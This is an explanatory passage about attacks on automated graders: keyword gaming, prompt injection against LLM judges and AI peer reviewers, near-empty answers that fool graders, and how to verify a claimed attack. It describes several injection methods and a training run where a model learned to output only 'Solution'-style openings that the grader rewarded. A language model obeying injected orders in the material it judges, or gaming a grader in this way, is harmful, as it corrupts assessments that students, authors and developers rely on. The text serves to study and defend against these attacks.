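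That may be too harsh, since he usually took the keywords from the assigned article or video and must have looked for relevant ones. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* gives a clearer example. Other users got full marks by copying the question into the answer box, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

More than 20,000 American schools were using Edgenuity at the time, but short answers made up only a small part of the work. The evidence is also anecdotal. The news stories rely on the same report by The Verge and on Simmons's posts, and they give no count of failed attempts. They also don't compare the marks for the two sentences with and without the keyword list, which would show whether the keywords earned the marks. One pupil who used keywords when "completely clueless" said they worked more often than not.

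Other scorers may respond differently. Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source programs that mark short answers. They made answers longer, reused words from the question and added general academic vocabulary. Cahill and colleagues report that some programs were much easier to fool than others, and that the programs' designs alone weren't enough to predict which ones.

### Scorers built on language models

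Repeated paragraphs and lists of keywords should be less effective against a language model, which reads words in context. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested this on a scorer they had developed at the company Acuity Insights. Students read about or watch a difficult situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and write a short answer about how to handle it. Language models judge whether the answer shows particular behaviours, such as proposing a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression turns those judgements into a mark from 1 to 5. The regression still combines features, as earlier scorers did, but each feature depends on the answer's meaning.

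Walsh and Ivan took 545 real answers, added various kinds of text to them, and ran the scorer again.

| Text added | Average length in words | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A sentence retelling the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 |

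Adding a copy of the answer lowered the average mark by 0.29. When Ravindran and Choi tried this on an earlier scorer built on a transformer, marks rose by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. A transformer-based scorer can therefore still be vulnerable to repetition, the oldest trick used against e-rater.

The stock sentence raised marks slightly. It resembles the phrases that candidates memorise for such tests, but its content is also relevant, so part of the increase may be deserved. The marks also became less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. If so, the average increase understates the benefit to weak candidates, who are the most likely to use the trick.

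Bad spelling also had little effect on the scores. Average marks stayed within 0.13 of the original until random errors affected more than 30 percent of the characters. This would be a fault in a writing exam, but Walsh and Ivan wanted to measure skills such as teamwork.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only one scorer, tested by its own developers. The answers were much shorter than essays, and the researchers made the same kinds of change to every answer without adjusting them in response to the marks. A person who could see each mark and try again, as the family in Los Angeles did, might find a more effective attack.

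Other automated markers have been worse at penalising nonsense. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports on systems that rated answers to questions about a text. When the organisers shuffled the words in an answer or submitted one unrelated to the question, ratings generally fell, but not to the near-zero level the organisers had hoped for.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model grader by answering science questions with the single word "solution." The model gave this answer full credit 4.6 percent of the time and partial credit another 5 percent. In one case, it credited the student with explaining that two solutions would have the same mass because they had the same concentration, an explanation the model had made up from the reference answer. E-rater, by contrast, overrates essays because of features they actually contain.

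An attacker can also address the model directly. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a small test on 100 essays by Estonian ninth-graders, which GPT-4.1 marked out of 27. The researchers added one sentence to the end of each essay, telling the model to disregard its marking instructions and award the maximum. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and the average gain was 6.43. The test covered only one model and one wording, so other models may be less susceptible. The attack requires no knowledge of which features the scorer rewards, but a human marker who read to the end would notice it at once.

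## Language models as graders

The sentence that researchers added to the Estonian essays could change the marks because GPT-4.1 received the marking instructions and the essay as parts of a single text. Language models normally grade this way, from one prompt that contains the criteria, the question and the submission. The verdict may be a mark out of 10, a yes or no, or the label of the better of two answers.

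### How an answer can pass for an instruction

Suppose a radio station asks listeners why sunsets are red and has a language model choose between two entries. The station's software joins the pieces into one prompt:

prompt = rules + question + entry A + entry B + "Reply A or B"

The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If "A" gets 0.7 and "B" gets 0.3, entry A wins. The station's software has the start and end positions of entry B, but the model has to infer them from the text. Training makes the model more likely to treat entry B as something to judge, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

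The listener who wrote entry B can exploit this by including an order to choose B, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. She can also imitate the layout of the prompt so that the model treats part of her entry as the station's text. Or she can leave out orders and add phrases common in good answers, hoping the model treats them as a sign of quality, as e-rater did with rare words.

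### One answer to every question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried all of these methods on three public benchmarks that rank language models by having GPT-4 grade their answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model to produce a win rate. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer out of 10. Developers have a reason to cheat because a high rank is good publicity for a new model.

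The researchers submitted programs that returned the same text for every question. They knew the wording of each benchmark's prompt and could query the grader, but assumed the test questions were secret. On AlpacaEval, texts that described themselves as accurate and complete won less than 1 percent of comparisons, and a direct instruction to choose the submission did no better.

They then wrote a text that imitated the prompt. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above it, a new question that asked for no output, and two empty answers with the benchmark's own labels. A grader that mistook this for the real comparison had to choose between two blanks. GPT-4 tended to pick the first of two equal answers, so they gave the first blank their own entry's label. They arranged the text so that it could also win when the benchmark showed the two entries in the opposite order.

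After attacking by hand, the researchers put a string of tokens in front of the text and had a program improve the string by random search. They ran the search on questions from a different, public collection.

| Benchmark, with GPT-4 as grader | Hand-written text | With automated search | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
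| Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

On AlpacaEval, the hand-written text alone beat the best verified model, and the search added 10 to 17 percentage points. On the other two benchmarks, it beat the best model only with the search. AlpacaEval adjusts scores for length so that models can't win by writing long answers, but the adjustment raised the score of this short, useless answer from 59.5 to 76.8 percent.

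The results were very different with Meta's Llama 3 models as graders. The hand-written text won only 2.9 percent of comparisons judged by the smaller model and 0.4 percent of those judged by the larger one. Automated search raised both figures to about 95 percent, so the attack's success against these graders came almost entirely from optimisation. The search ran for 8,192 rounds, compared with 384 for GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

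Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may have resisted the hand-written text because they were worse at following instructions. The larger one was still nearly as good at grading as GPT-4, agreeing with human preferences 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for GPT-4. These tests used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, so the win rates are a poor guide to how today's graders would respond.

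### Graders that accept a colon

A grader that is given the correct answer should be harder to fool. Developers use such graders to train other models on mathematics and science questions. The grader receives the question, the correct answer and the response from the model being trained, and classifies the response as correct or incorrect. Training then makes the model more likely to produce whatever the grader marks as correct.

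Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when one of these training runs collapsed. The trainee had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader kept marking as correct. The trainee had found this attack by trial and error because the grader rewarded it, and no person had designed it.

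The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers by hand. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one to a range of graders on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general knowledge. None of them answers a question, so every acceptance is an error.

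| Grader | Average false acceptance rate | Highest rate for one answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The averages combine very different results from different question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7 percent of questions in a set of school competition mathematics, but on none in a set covering many subjects. Testing it only on the second set would have missed this weakness.

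Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on real answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But it also accepted two-thirds of the near-empty answers, so its agreement with people, like e-rater's, was a poor guide to how it would handle attacks.

Openings like "Thought process:" usually come before a worked solution, so a grader might take them as a sign that one is there. That doesn't explain why graders also accept a blank space. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, and Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6 percent to zero. When the prompt included the question, the grader may have solved the problem itself and compared the correct answer with its own solution instead of the response. On open-ended reasoning questions, leaving out the question lowered the rate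 only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, and a grader often needs the question to judge such answers.

### Retraining the grader

Zhao and colleagues also trained a grader to reject empty openings. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They added the sentences to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data. The new grader accepted 0.1 percent of the near-empty answers on average, and 2.9 percent in the worst case. None of the ten test answers was in the added data.

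Most of this improvement came from the existing data. Other researchers had already reduced the average from 12.6 to 1.1 percent by training an earlier grader from the same model on the 160,000 answers alone. The added sentences mattered more in the worst case, reducing the rate from 11.5 to 2.9 percent. On real answers, the new grader agreed with human judgements about as well as the earlier one, with a kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91.

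This is good evidence that training can stop a grader from accepting a known kind of empty answer without making it reject correct ones. The researchers didn't test an attacker who adapts to the new grader. They suggest studying phrases at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, which the added data doesn't cover.

### Orders hidden in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (2025) reported that research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The papers were on arXiv, a public server where researchers post work before formal peer review. Some reviewers have a language model read a paper and write the review. The instructions were in white or microscopic letters, which people don't notice but software extracts from the file with the rest of the text.

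Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for typical phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW" and found 18 papers with hidden prompts, one more than the newspaper had reported. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The remaining three included an outline of the review for the model to follow, with four great strengths and a few trivial weaknesses.

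The same searches on four other preprint servers found nothing. But a search for known phrases misses instructions worded differently, and authors can delete an instruction before they post the paper publicly. Lin therefore treats 18 as a minimum. The count also doesn't show whether any of these instructions reached a reviewer's language model or changed a decision.

One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin finds this defence hard to believe, because the instructions all benefited the author, and someone who only wanted to catch such reviewers could have asked for something harmless or absurd. Many of the instructions used nearly identical wording, which suggests that some authors copied a trick they had seen.

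The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) calls such orders scientific misconduct on its *Publication Ethics* page, even though it banned its 2025 reviewers from using language models to write reviews. It compares the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take it. ICML found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted. It reported the authors to its board but didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, treats a hidden order as attempted collusion and holds the reviewer responsible for whatever the model writes.

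### Organisers use the same trick

ICML itself hid instructions in the papers submitted to its 2026 conference, to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The instructions directed the model to include two phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by chance. They found 795 reviews containing both phrases, by 506 people, and rejected 497 papers because a reviewer connected with the submission had broken the rule.

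NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers to catch AI-written reviews in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, who at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had hidden the instruction. He withdrew his objection after finding another hidden instruction in a second paper. A hidden instruction therefore no longer proves that an author cheated, and an investigator has to check the version the author submitted.

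### Clean and altered copies of 898 papers

The discovery on arXiv showed that authors tried to influence AI reviewers. To test whether this works, Li, Xiong and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, 2026) had 12 language models review 898 machine-learning papers with and without a hidden instruction to give only a positive review. They used a font that displayed the instruction as an ordinary copyright notice, while the text stored in the file still contained the instruction. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

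The researchers treated a score of 8 out of 10 as good enough for acceptance. They counted how many papers that a model had scored below 8 in the clean version reached 8 or more with the order added.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
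| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

Newer models weren't necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 both came out in 2026, but the order raised most papers to a score of 8 or more with Gemini and almost none with GPT-5.4. The study's Google and Anthropic models all come from those companies' smaller, cheaper lines, so the results may not apply to their strongest models.

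Strict reviewers have an advantage on this measure because their scores have further to rise. GPT-5.4 was strict, giving at least 88 percent of the clean papers in each group a score below 8. But strictness alone doesn't explain the difference, because the order raised GPT-5.4's score by any amount for only 7 to 13 percent of those papers, compared with 73 to 74 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these few increases for GPT-5.4 may be due to chance, but Li and colleagues don't report how often scores fell or how much they varied between repeated reviews of the same clean paper.

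Llama-3.3-70B gave a score of at least 8 to more than 93 percent of the clean papers, so an author had little to gain from hiding an instruction in one. Without the scores for the clean versions, the high scores for the altered papers could have been mistaken for the result of a very successful attack.

In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, some wordings of the order worked much better than others, and in its most effective position it raised 91 percent of scores. Repeating the order didn't reliably help. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried disguised orders and changed up to 86.26 percent of decisions by open models.

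Li's results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may differ from ICML's because the hidden instructions asked for different things. Shortly before ICML's 2026 deadline, its organisers found that most of the leading models they tested followed the hidden instructions over 80 percent of the time. Those instructions asked for two harmless phrases, while Li and colleagues told the model to ignore its instructions and praise the paper. A model may have learned to resist an obvious attempt at manipulation and still follow a harmless request in the same place. If so, resistance to the stock instructions found on arXiv doesn't mean that a model can tell instructions from content.

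### Rewriting without a hidden order

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that repeatedly revised a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments, without changing the scientific evidence. Across three reviewer models, the attack succeeded 75.1 percent of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a 10-point scale.

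*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single rewrite by a language model is enough to raise a paper's scores, and calls this "paper laundering". The practice breaks no current conference rule, since authors may use AI to improve their writing. Part of the increase may be deserved, because clear writing is a merit. Human reviewers could help settle how much is deserved by scoring both versions without knowing which is which.

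### What the defences achieved

The simplest defence is to mark where the submission begins and ends and tell the grader to treat everything between the marks as material to judge. AlpacaEval's prompt already put each answer in quotation marks in a labelled field, but Zheng and colleagues bypassed this by imitating the labels. Software could remove such imitations before building the prompt, though they didn't test this.

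The paper tested whether keeping the prompt's wording secret would prevent the attack. It ran the automated search on four reworded versions of AlpacaEval's prompt, then tried the resulting text on the original prompt, with the smaller Llama model as grader. The text still won 92.1 percent of comparisons. This shows that secrecy doesn't stop an automated search, but it is weak evidence about manual attacks, because the hand-written text had hardly worked on that grader to begin with.

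Other defences filter out suspicious text. Zheng and colleagues tried a filter that measures perplexity, or how unlikely a text is according to a language model. They set the limit just high enough to let through every answer from the reference model, and their hand-written text passed too. It copied the format of an ordinary prompt, so it didn't look like gibberish.

*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested filters on research papers with hidden instructions. A general safety filter and classifiers that judged the whole paper caught none of these papers, because the instruction was a small part of a long document. Comparing short passages with known attacks worked much better. The researchers also tried this method on 17 of the real papers that Lin had found. Those papers are an easy test for a method that looks for known wording, because many of them used the same few phrases.

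Lin proposes a check that doesn't depend on an attack's wording. Software would extract the text from a file, read the text from a picture of each page, and compare the two. White letters would appear only in the extracted text. The font that Li and colleagues used would also produce a mismatch, because the picture would show a copyright notice where the file contains an instruction. Lin gives no figures for how many attacks the check would catch or how often equations and poor scans would cause false alarms. The check also can't catch visible attacks, such as the sentence at the end of the Estonian essays.

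Using several graders and taking a majority vote helps only under certain conditions. If five graders make independent errors and each accepts a bad answer with probability p, then:

P(majority accepts) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each run of a grader has a 30 percent chance of accepting a bad answer, a majority vote of five independent runs lowers that chance to 16 percent. If each run has a 70 percent chance, the vote raises it to 84 percent. Five runs of one model are also likely to share the same weakness.

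Zhao and colleagues asked a grader to write out its reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate rose from 87.6 to 95.5 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. Voting alone could not have caused the smaller model's large increase, so most of it must have come from asking for written reasoning. Averaged across all five question sets, though, the larger model's rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, so the method's effect is hard to predict. A panel of different models might do better than several runs of one model if their weaknesses differ, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure that.

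A person reading the answer would immediately reject a colon or a block of text imitating a prompt, but would miss white text. People can also check an automated system's accusations. ICML's organisers read every review that their software flagged, to make sure the reviewer hadn't only mentioned the hidden instruction. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000, but that figure doesn't account for reviewers who escaped detection.

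Lin describes a more limited use of AI at another conference, AAAI-26, where every paper gets an AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review contains a summary and technical criticism but no score. A hidden instruction in a paper therefore can't raise a score that counts towards acceptance, though it could still soften the criticism that the human decision-makers read.

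## How to test whether a claimed attack is real

An attack's single success may be due to luck, a change in the input's true label, or a mistake the model would have made anyway. A few quick tests can rule these out. Their order matters because the early tests determine which inputs count in the later ones.

Suppose a council uses a model to score pothole reports for urgency from 0 to 100. The council inspects a hole the next day if its report scores 60 or more, and within a month otherwise. A tester reports a shallow hole through the council's web form, which shows her a score of 55. When she adds "I noticed it on my way home from a school reunion", the score rises to 71. She suspects that the model treats the word "school" as a sign of danger to children, but so far she has one success on one report.

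### Is the true label still the same?

The sentence has fooled the model only if the hole is still not urgent. Some published attacks fail this test. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes one that replaces "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which turns a negative opinion into a positive one. The school sentence may have a similar problem, because a reader could take it to mean that the hole is near a school.

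The tester is the wrong person to judge whether an edit is harmless, since she hopes it is. She needs judges who don't know the purpose of the test. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) describes shuffling original and altered texts together, having five people label them, and taking the majority's answer. For *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), the researchers made one in every ten questions a quality check and dropped workers who got more than a fifth of these wrong.

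The judges should also rate unaltered texts, because people disagree about those too. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tests validity by comparing how often people agree with the original label on altered and unaltered texts. If they agree significantly less often on the altered texts, many of those texts are invalid.

For the pothole reports, the tester asks six highway inspectors to rate urgency. Three inspectors see each version of a report, and nobody sees both, because comparing them would reveal the edit.

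This step can remove a large share of the apparent successes. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small check in which 59 percent of one attack's altered texts kept their label, and 50 percent of another's. The paper warns that such rates depend on the judges' instructions and strictness, for which there are no standard settings. The rates are therefore useful for comparing attacks rated by the same judges, but not attacks from different papers.

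Judges can't settle every case. A speed limit or an applicant's income is a fact, so the tester has to look it up.

### The clean version and the harmless change

Next, as with the listings on the lettings site, the model has to handle the unaltered report correctly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that some papers count any change in the model's answer as a successful attack, even if the first answer was wrong. The result is easier to interpret if the tester leaves out the inputs that the model already gets wrong and says how many she left out.

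She then has to show that a harmless change of similar size doesn't have the same effect, because any added sentence makes the report longer and the model may score longer reports higher. So she writes a third version with the sentence "I noticed it on my way home from a rugby reunion", which matches the attack sentence in length, position and grammar but lacks the suspected cue. If this version crosses the threshold nearly as often, the word "school" is not the cause. The blank sticky notes in the SCAM photographs served the same purpose.

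Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes to each image and checking that they succeed less often than the calculated attack. Writing 10,000 sentences by hand is impractical, but one well-matched sentence tests the suspected cause more directly than random text would.

The tester should submit the three versions in mixed order and close together in time. If she scored the clean reports on Monday and the altered ones on Friday, an update to the model in between could look like an effect of the sentence.

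### Testing the winner on new inputs

The tester found the school sentence by trying 30 different sentences on the same report. Suppose that none of them had any real effect, but that a model's scores shift a little whenever the text changes, so each sentence had a 5 percent chance of an accidental success. If these chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 1 − 0.215 = 0.785

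Someone who tries 30 useless sentences would therefore find an apparent attack 79 percent of the time, rising to over 99 percent with 100 sentences. Submitting the winning report again wouldn't reveal the problem if the model always gives the same text the same score.

Testing the winning sentence on new reports would help show whether its success was due to chance. If a useless sentence has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on each report, it would succeed on three or more of ten new reports only about 1 percent of the time.

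The tester therefore needs two separate groups of reports. She develops the attack on a search set and tests it on a confirmation set, which she does not use until she has chosen the sentence, the harmless control and the rule for counting a success. If she rewords the sentence after seeing the result, the confirmation set becomes part of the search, and she has to collect new reports for confirmation.

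### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose the attack works on all ten reports in a confirmation set. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of ten successes is p¹⁰. The lowest rate that fits the result reasonably well is the one that would produce ten successes 5 percent of the time:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) = 0.741

Ten successes in ten trials therefore support only the claim that the true success rate is above about 74 percent. This is a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound, so the method sets the bound above the true rate at most one time in 20. Claiming a rate above 90 percent requires 29 successes without a failure, and claiming one above 95 percent requires 59. The four words that the owner of the party house added worked on seven of nine other listings, which supports only a rate above about 45 percent.

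These figures are valid only if the trials are independent, and trials on near-copies of one input are not. Suppose the tester rewords the report of the shallow hole in ten ways. All ten versions start at about 55, so whatever pushes one over 60 will probably push the others over too. The ten versions therefore amount to little more than one trial, and one success in one trial supports only the claim that the success rate is above 5 percent.

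Statisticians estimate the effect of partial overlap with this formula:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number of versions of each original, and r is the correlation between the results for versions of the same original. If a tester writes four versions of each of ten reports and r is 0.8, her 40 trials are equivalent to 40/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 12, independent trials. By the same reasoning, Wittel and Wu's thousands of versions of one spam email are close to a single trial.

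### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

A confirmed result still comes from one person using one set of materials. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines three ways of checking a result. Researchers repeat a result when they get it again themselves. An independent group reproduces the result when it uses the original researchers' materials to get it, and replicates the result when it uses materials it developed completely independently.

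Older papers may use the last two terms the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped them to match other sciences. If a paper earned a "replicated" badge before mid-May 2020, ACM would now call its result reproduced. Other organizations also use the current definitions, including ETAPS, a group of software conferences that bases its badges on them.

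The tester has repeated her result if she submits the same reports to the same version of the model a day later and gets the same result. A second team has reproduced it if they get the same result with her reports and her sentence. A team has replicated it if they know only that mentions of a school raise the score and confirm this with their own reports and sentences. Replication is stronger evidence because it shows that the effect doesn't depend on something peculiar to her texts.

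Trying the sentence on a new model tests transfer, which these terms don't cover because they describe ways of getting the same measurement again. If the attack fails on the new model, the original finding still stands.

The numbers don't have to match exactly. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), an earlier version of the definitions, requires results to agree only within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, as long as the differences don't change the main claims. A team that got 24 successes in 40 would have confirmed the tester's finding of 27, but a team that got 3 would not have.

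Published work can be hard to reproduce even when the researchers have shared their code. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of automated attacks, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers that proposed defences for image classifiers and linked to code. They got the defences from only 46 papers working. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. A manual attack is easier to share because it may be a single sentence, but its target is harder to preserve.

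### A transfer table with the failures left in

*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in security research on language models, warns against the "surrogate fallacy", or claiming that a result applies to models nobody has tested. To avoid this, the tester lists the models she wants to try before she starts testing, then gives the results for all of them. In the table below, a success is a report that crossed the model's own threshold for an urgent inspection but that the inspectors rated as not urgent.

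| Model | Clean reports scored correctly, out of 48 | Successes with "school" | Successes with "rugby" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's model, version 3.2 | 40 | 27 | 1 |
| Council's model, version 3.1 | 38 | 29 | 2 |
| Neighbouring council's model | 41 | 3 | 2 |
| Language model given the council's written rules | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| County's model | Not tested, access refused | | |

The sentence works on both versions of the council's model, but they probably share most of their training data, so the second result is little evidence that it works on other models. The three successes on the neighbouring council's model are not evidence of even weak transfer, because the rugby sentence had two successes there. The failure on all 44 reports with the language model does not rule out a low success rate, since an attack that truly works 6 or 7 percent of the time would fail on all 44 about one time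 in 20. The last row stays in the table because a reader might otherwise assume that the tester had tried every model she could think of.

### What to record

A product name doesn't identify the model behind it. *Chasing Shadows* gives "GPT-4" as an example of too vague a description and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as one that is precise enough. Researchers should also say whether they used a model through its programming interface or its website, because the two may add different hidden instructions or filter content differently. They should report the date, because a company can change a model without changing its name, and the settings, because some of them control how much a language model's answers vary between runs.

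Preprocessing is everything that happens to an input before it reaches the model. If the council's form cuts reports off after 1,000 characters, a sentence added at the end of a long report never reaches the model, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the attack failed. She should save the text the model received, if she can get it.

The number of queries and the hours of work show how much effort the attack took, and the phishing contest showed how misleading one can be without the other. The failed attempts are just as important, because a reader who sees only the winning sentence can't tell whether the tester tried one sentence or 30, and so can't judge how likely it was that one would succeed by accident.

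Good records also help when a company withdraws a model that it runs on its own servers, because nobody outside the company can then test the attack on that model again. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that companies often update such models without saying so, which can make results nearly impossible to reproduce.

If the tester has kept every input and output, other people can still have new judges rate the labels, recount the successes, recalculate the confidence bound and look for near-copies among the trials. They can't tell from her files alone whether the outputs are genuine, although the company's logs might confirm it. They can also try the attack on the replacement model, but that would test whether the attack transfers, and a failure could just mean that the company had fixed the weakness. The best protection is for a second team to run the test while the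 model is still available. Models that anyone can download don't have this problem, because the tester can keep a copy.

### Guidance written for defences

The most detailed advice on testing comes from research on defences against optimised attacks. Carlini and colleagues wrote their advice because other researchers had quickly broken most published defences. They call for adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined 13 defences accepted at leading conferences and got past all of them. The researchers behind nearly all of these defences had tried adaptive attacks, but often by reusing one that had beaten an earlier defence.

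Much of this advice also applies to manual attacks. Carlini and colleagues want a threat model precise enough that an experiment could disprove the claim. They also suggest checking that the test works. Any attack should eventually succeed if there is no limit on the changes, because the input can be turned into a real member of the other class. To check this, the tester can submit a report of a deep hole outside a school gate. If that also scores below 60, probably either the test is faulty or the model is too poor for the attack to matter.

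They add that many nearly identical attacks are less useful than a few different ones. Ten rewordings of the school sentence would reveal less about the council's model than one sentence based on another idea, such as a polite request for speed. They also recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks works on it, rather than averaging the attacks' success rates.

Tramèr and colleagues start with a guess about why a defence might fail and try the simplest attack that would test it. They add complexity only if that attack fails, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. Papers that break defences usually show only the final attack, so Tramèr and colleagues describe the whole process. They also contacted the researchers behind every defence and offered them code or examples to check the attacks. One group didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the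 attacks worked.

If the council retrained its model to ignore the word "school", an adaptive tester would try "nursery" or "pupils" next. Resubmitting the old sentence would show only that the model had learned it. Lowd and Meek tested their retrained spam filters only in this limited way.

Other advice, such as checking that the algorithm has run for enough steps or is maximising the right quantity, applies only to computed attacks. Both papers also concentrate on attackers who can see inside the model. Carlini and colleagues explain that a model that resists these attackers will also resist those who see only its outputs, but that the reverse isn't true. A manual attack without inside access can therefore show that a model is weak, but its failure is poor evidence that the model is strong.

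In 2019, Carlini and colleagues called optimisation by far the most powerful form of attack. That is still true of image classifiers, but according to Rando and colleagues, the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences for language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Human testers in the study succeeded in every scenario where a fixed set of known attacks had failed.

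Tramèr and colleagues also claimed that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the language-model agent that did best against real defences broke 21 percent of them without human help. Another agent broke 75 percent of a set of defences rewritten as exercises, but only 13 percent of the real ones. These results show that the claim is false if taken strictly, but they date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

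Independent checking may have become less common. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers have used adaptive attacks to break more than 50 published defences, but says that fewer such checks are likely for language models because they cost so much more. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks programs for optimised attacks by testing them under the same conditions.

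### Could anyone carry out the attack?

A finding can pass every test described so far and still depend on something no attacker could do. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers judge attacks much less strictly than defences. Their main example is a published attack that lets a hospital worker hide improper access to patient records from a model that detects unusual activity. The full version assumes the worker can see inside the model and knows every entry in the access log. Even a weaker version requires the worker to know about 24,700 of the roughly 82,500 entries for a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140.

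Eykholt and colleagues suggest asking what an attacker would need beforehand, and whether getting it would reveal a larger security problem than the model's weakness. The hospital attack would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the model entirely. In the slides *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini similarly checks whether an attack has a realistic threat model, a real target, and a new idea. The pothole attack's threat model is realistic, since anyone who reports a hole can add a sentence to the report.

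### Why failed attempts don't prove robustness

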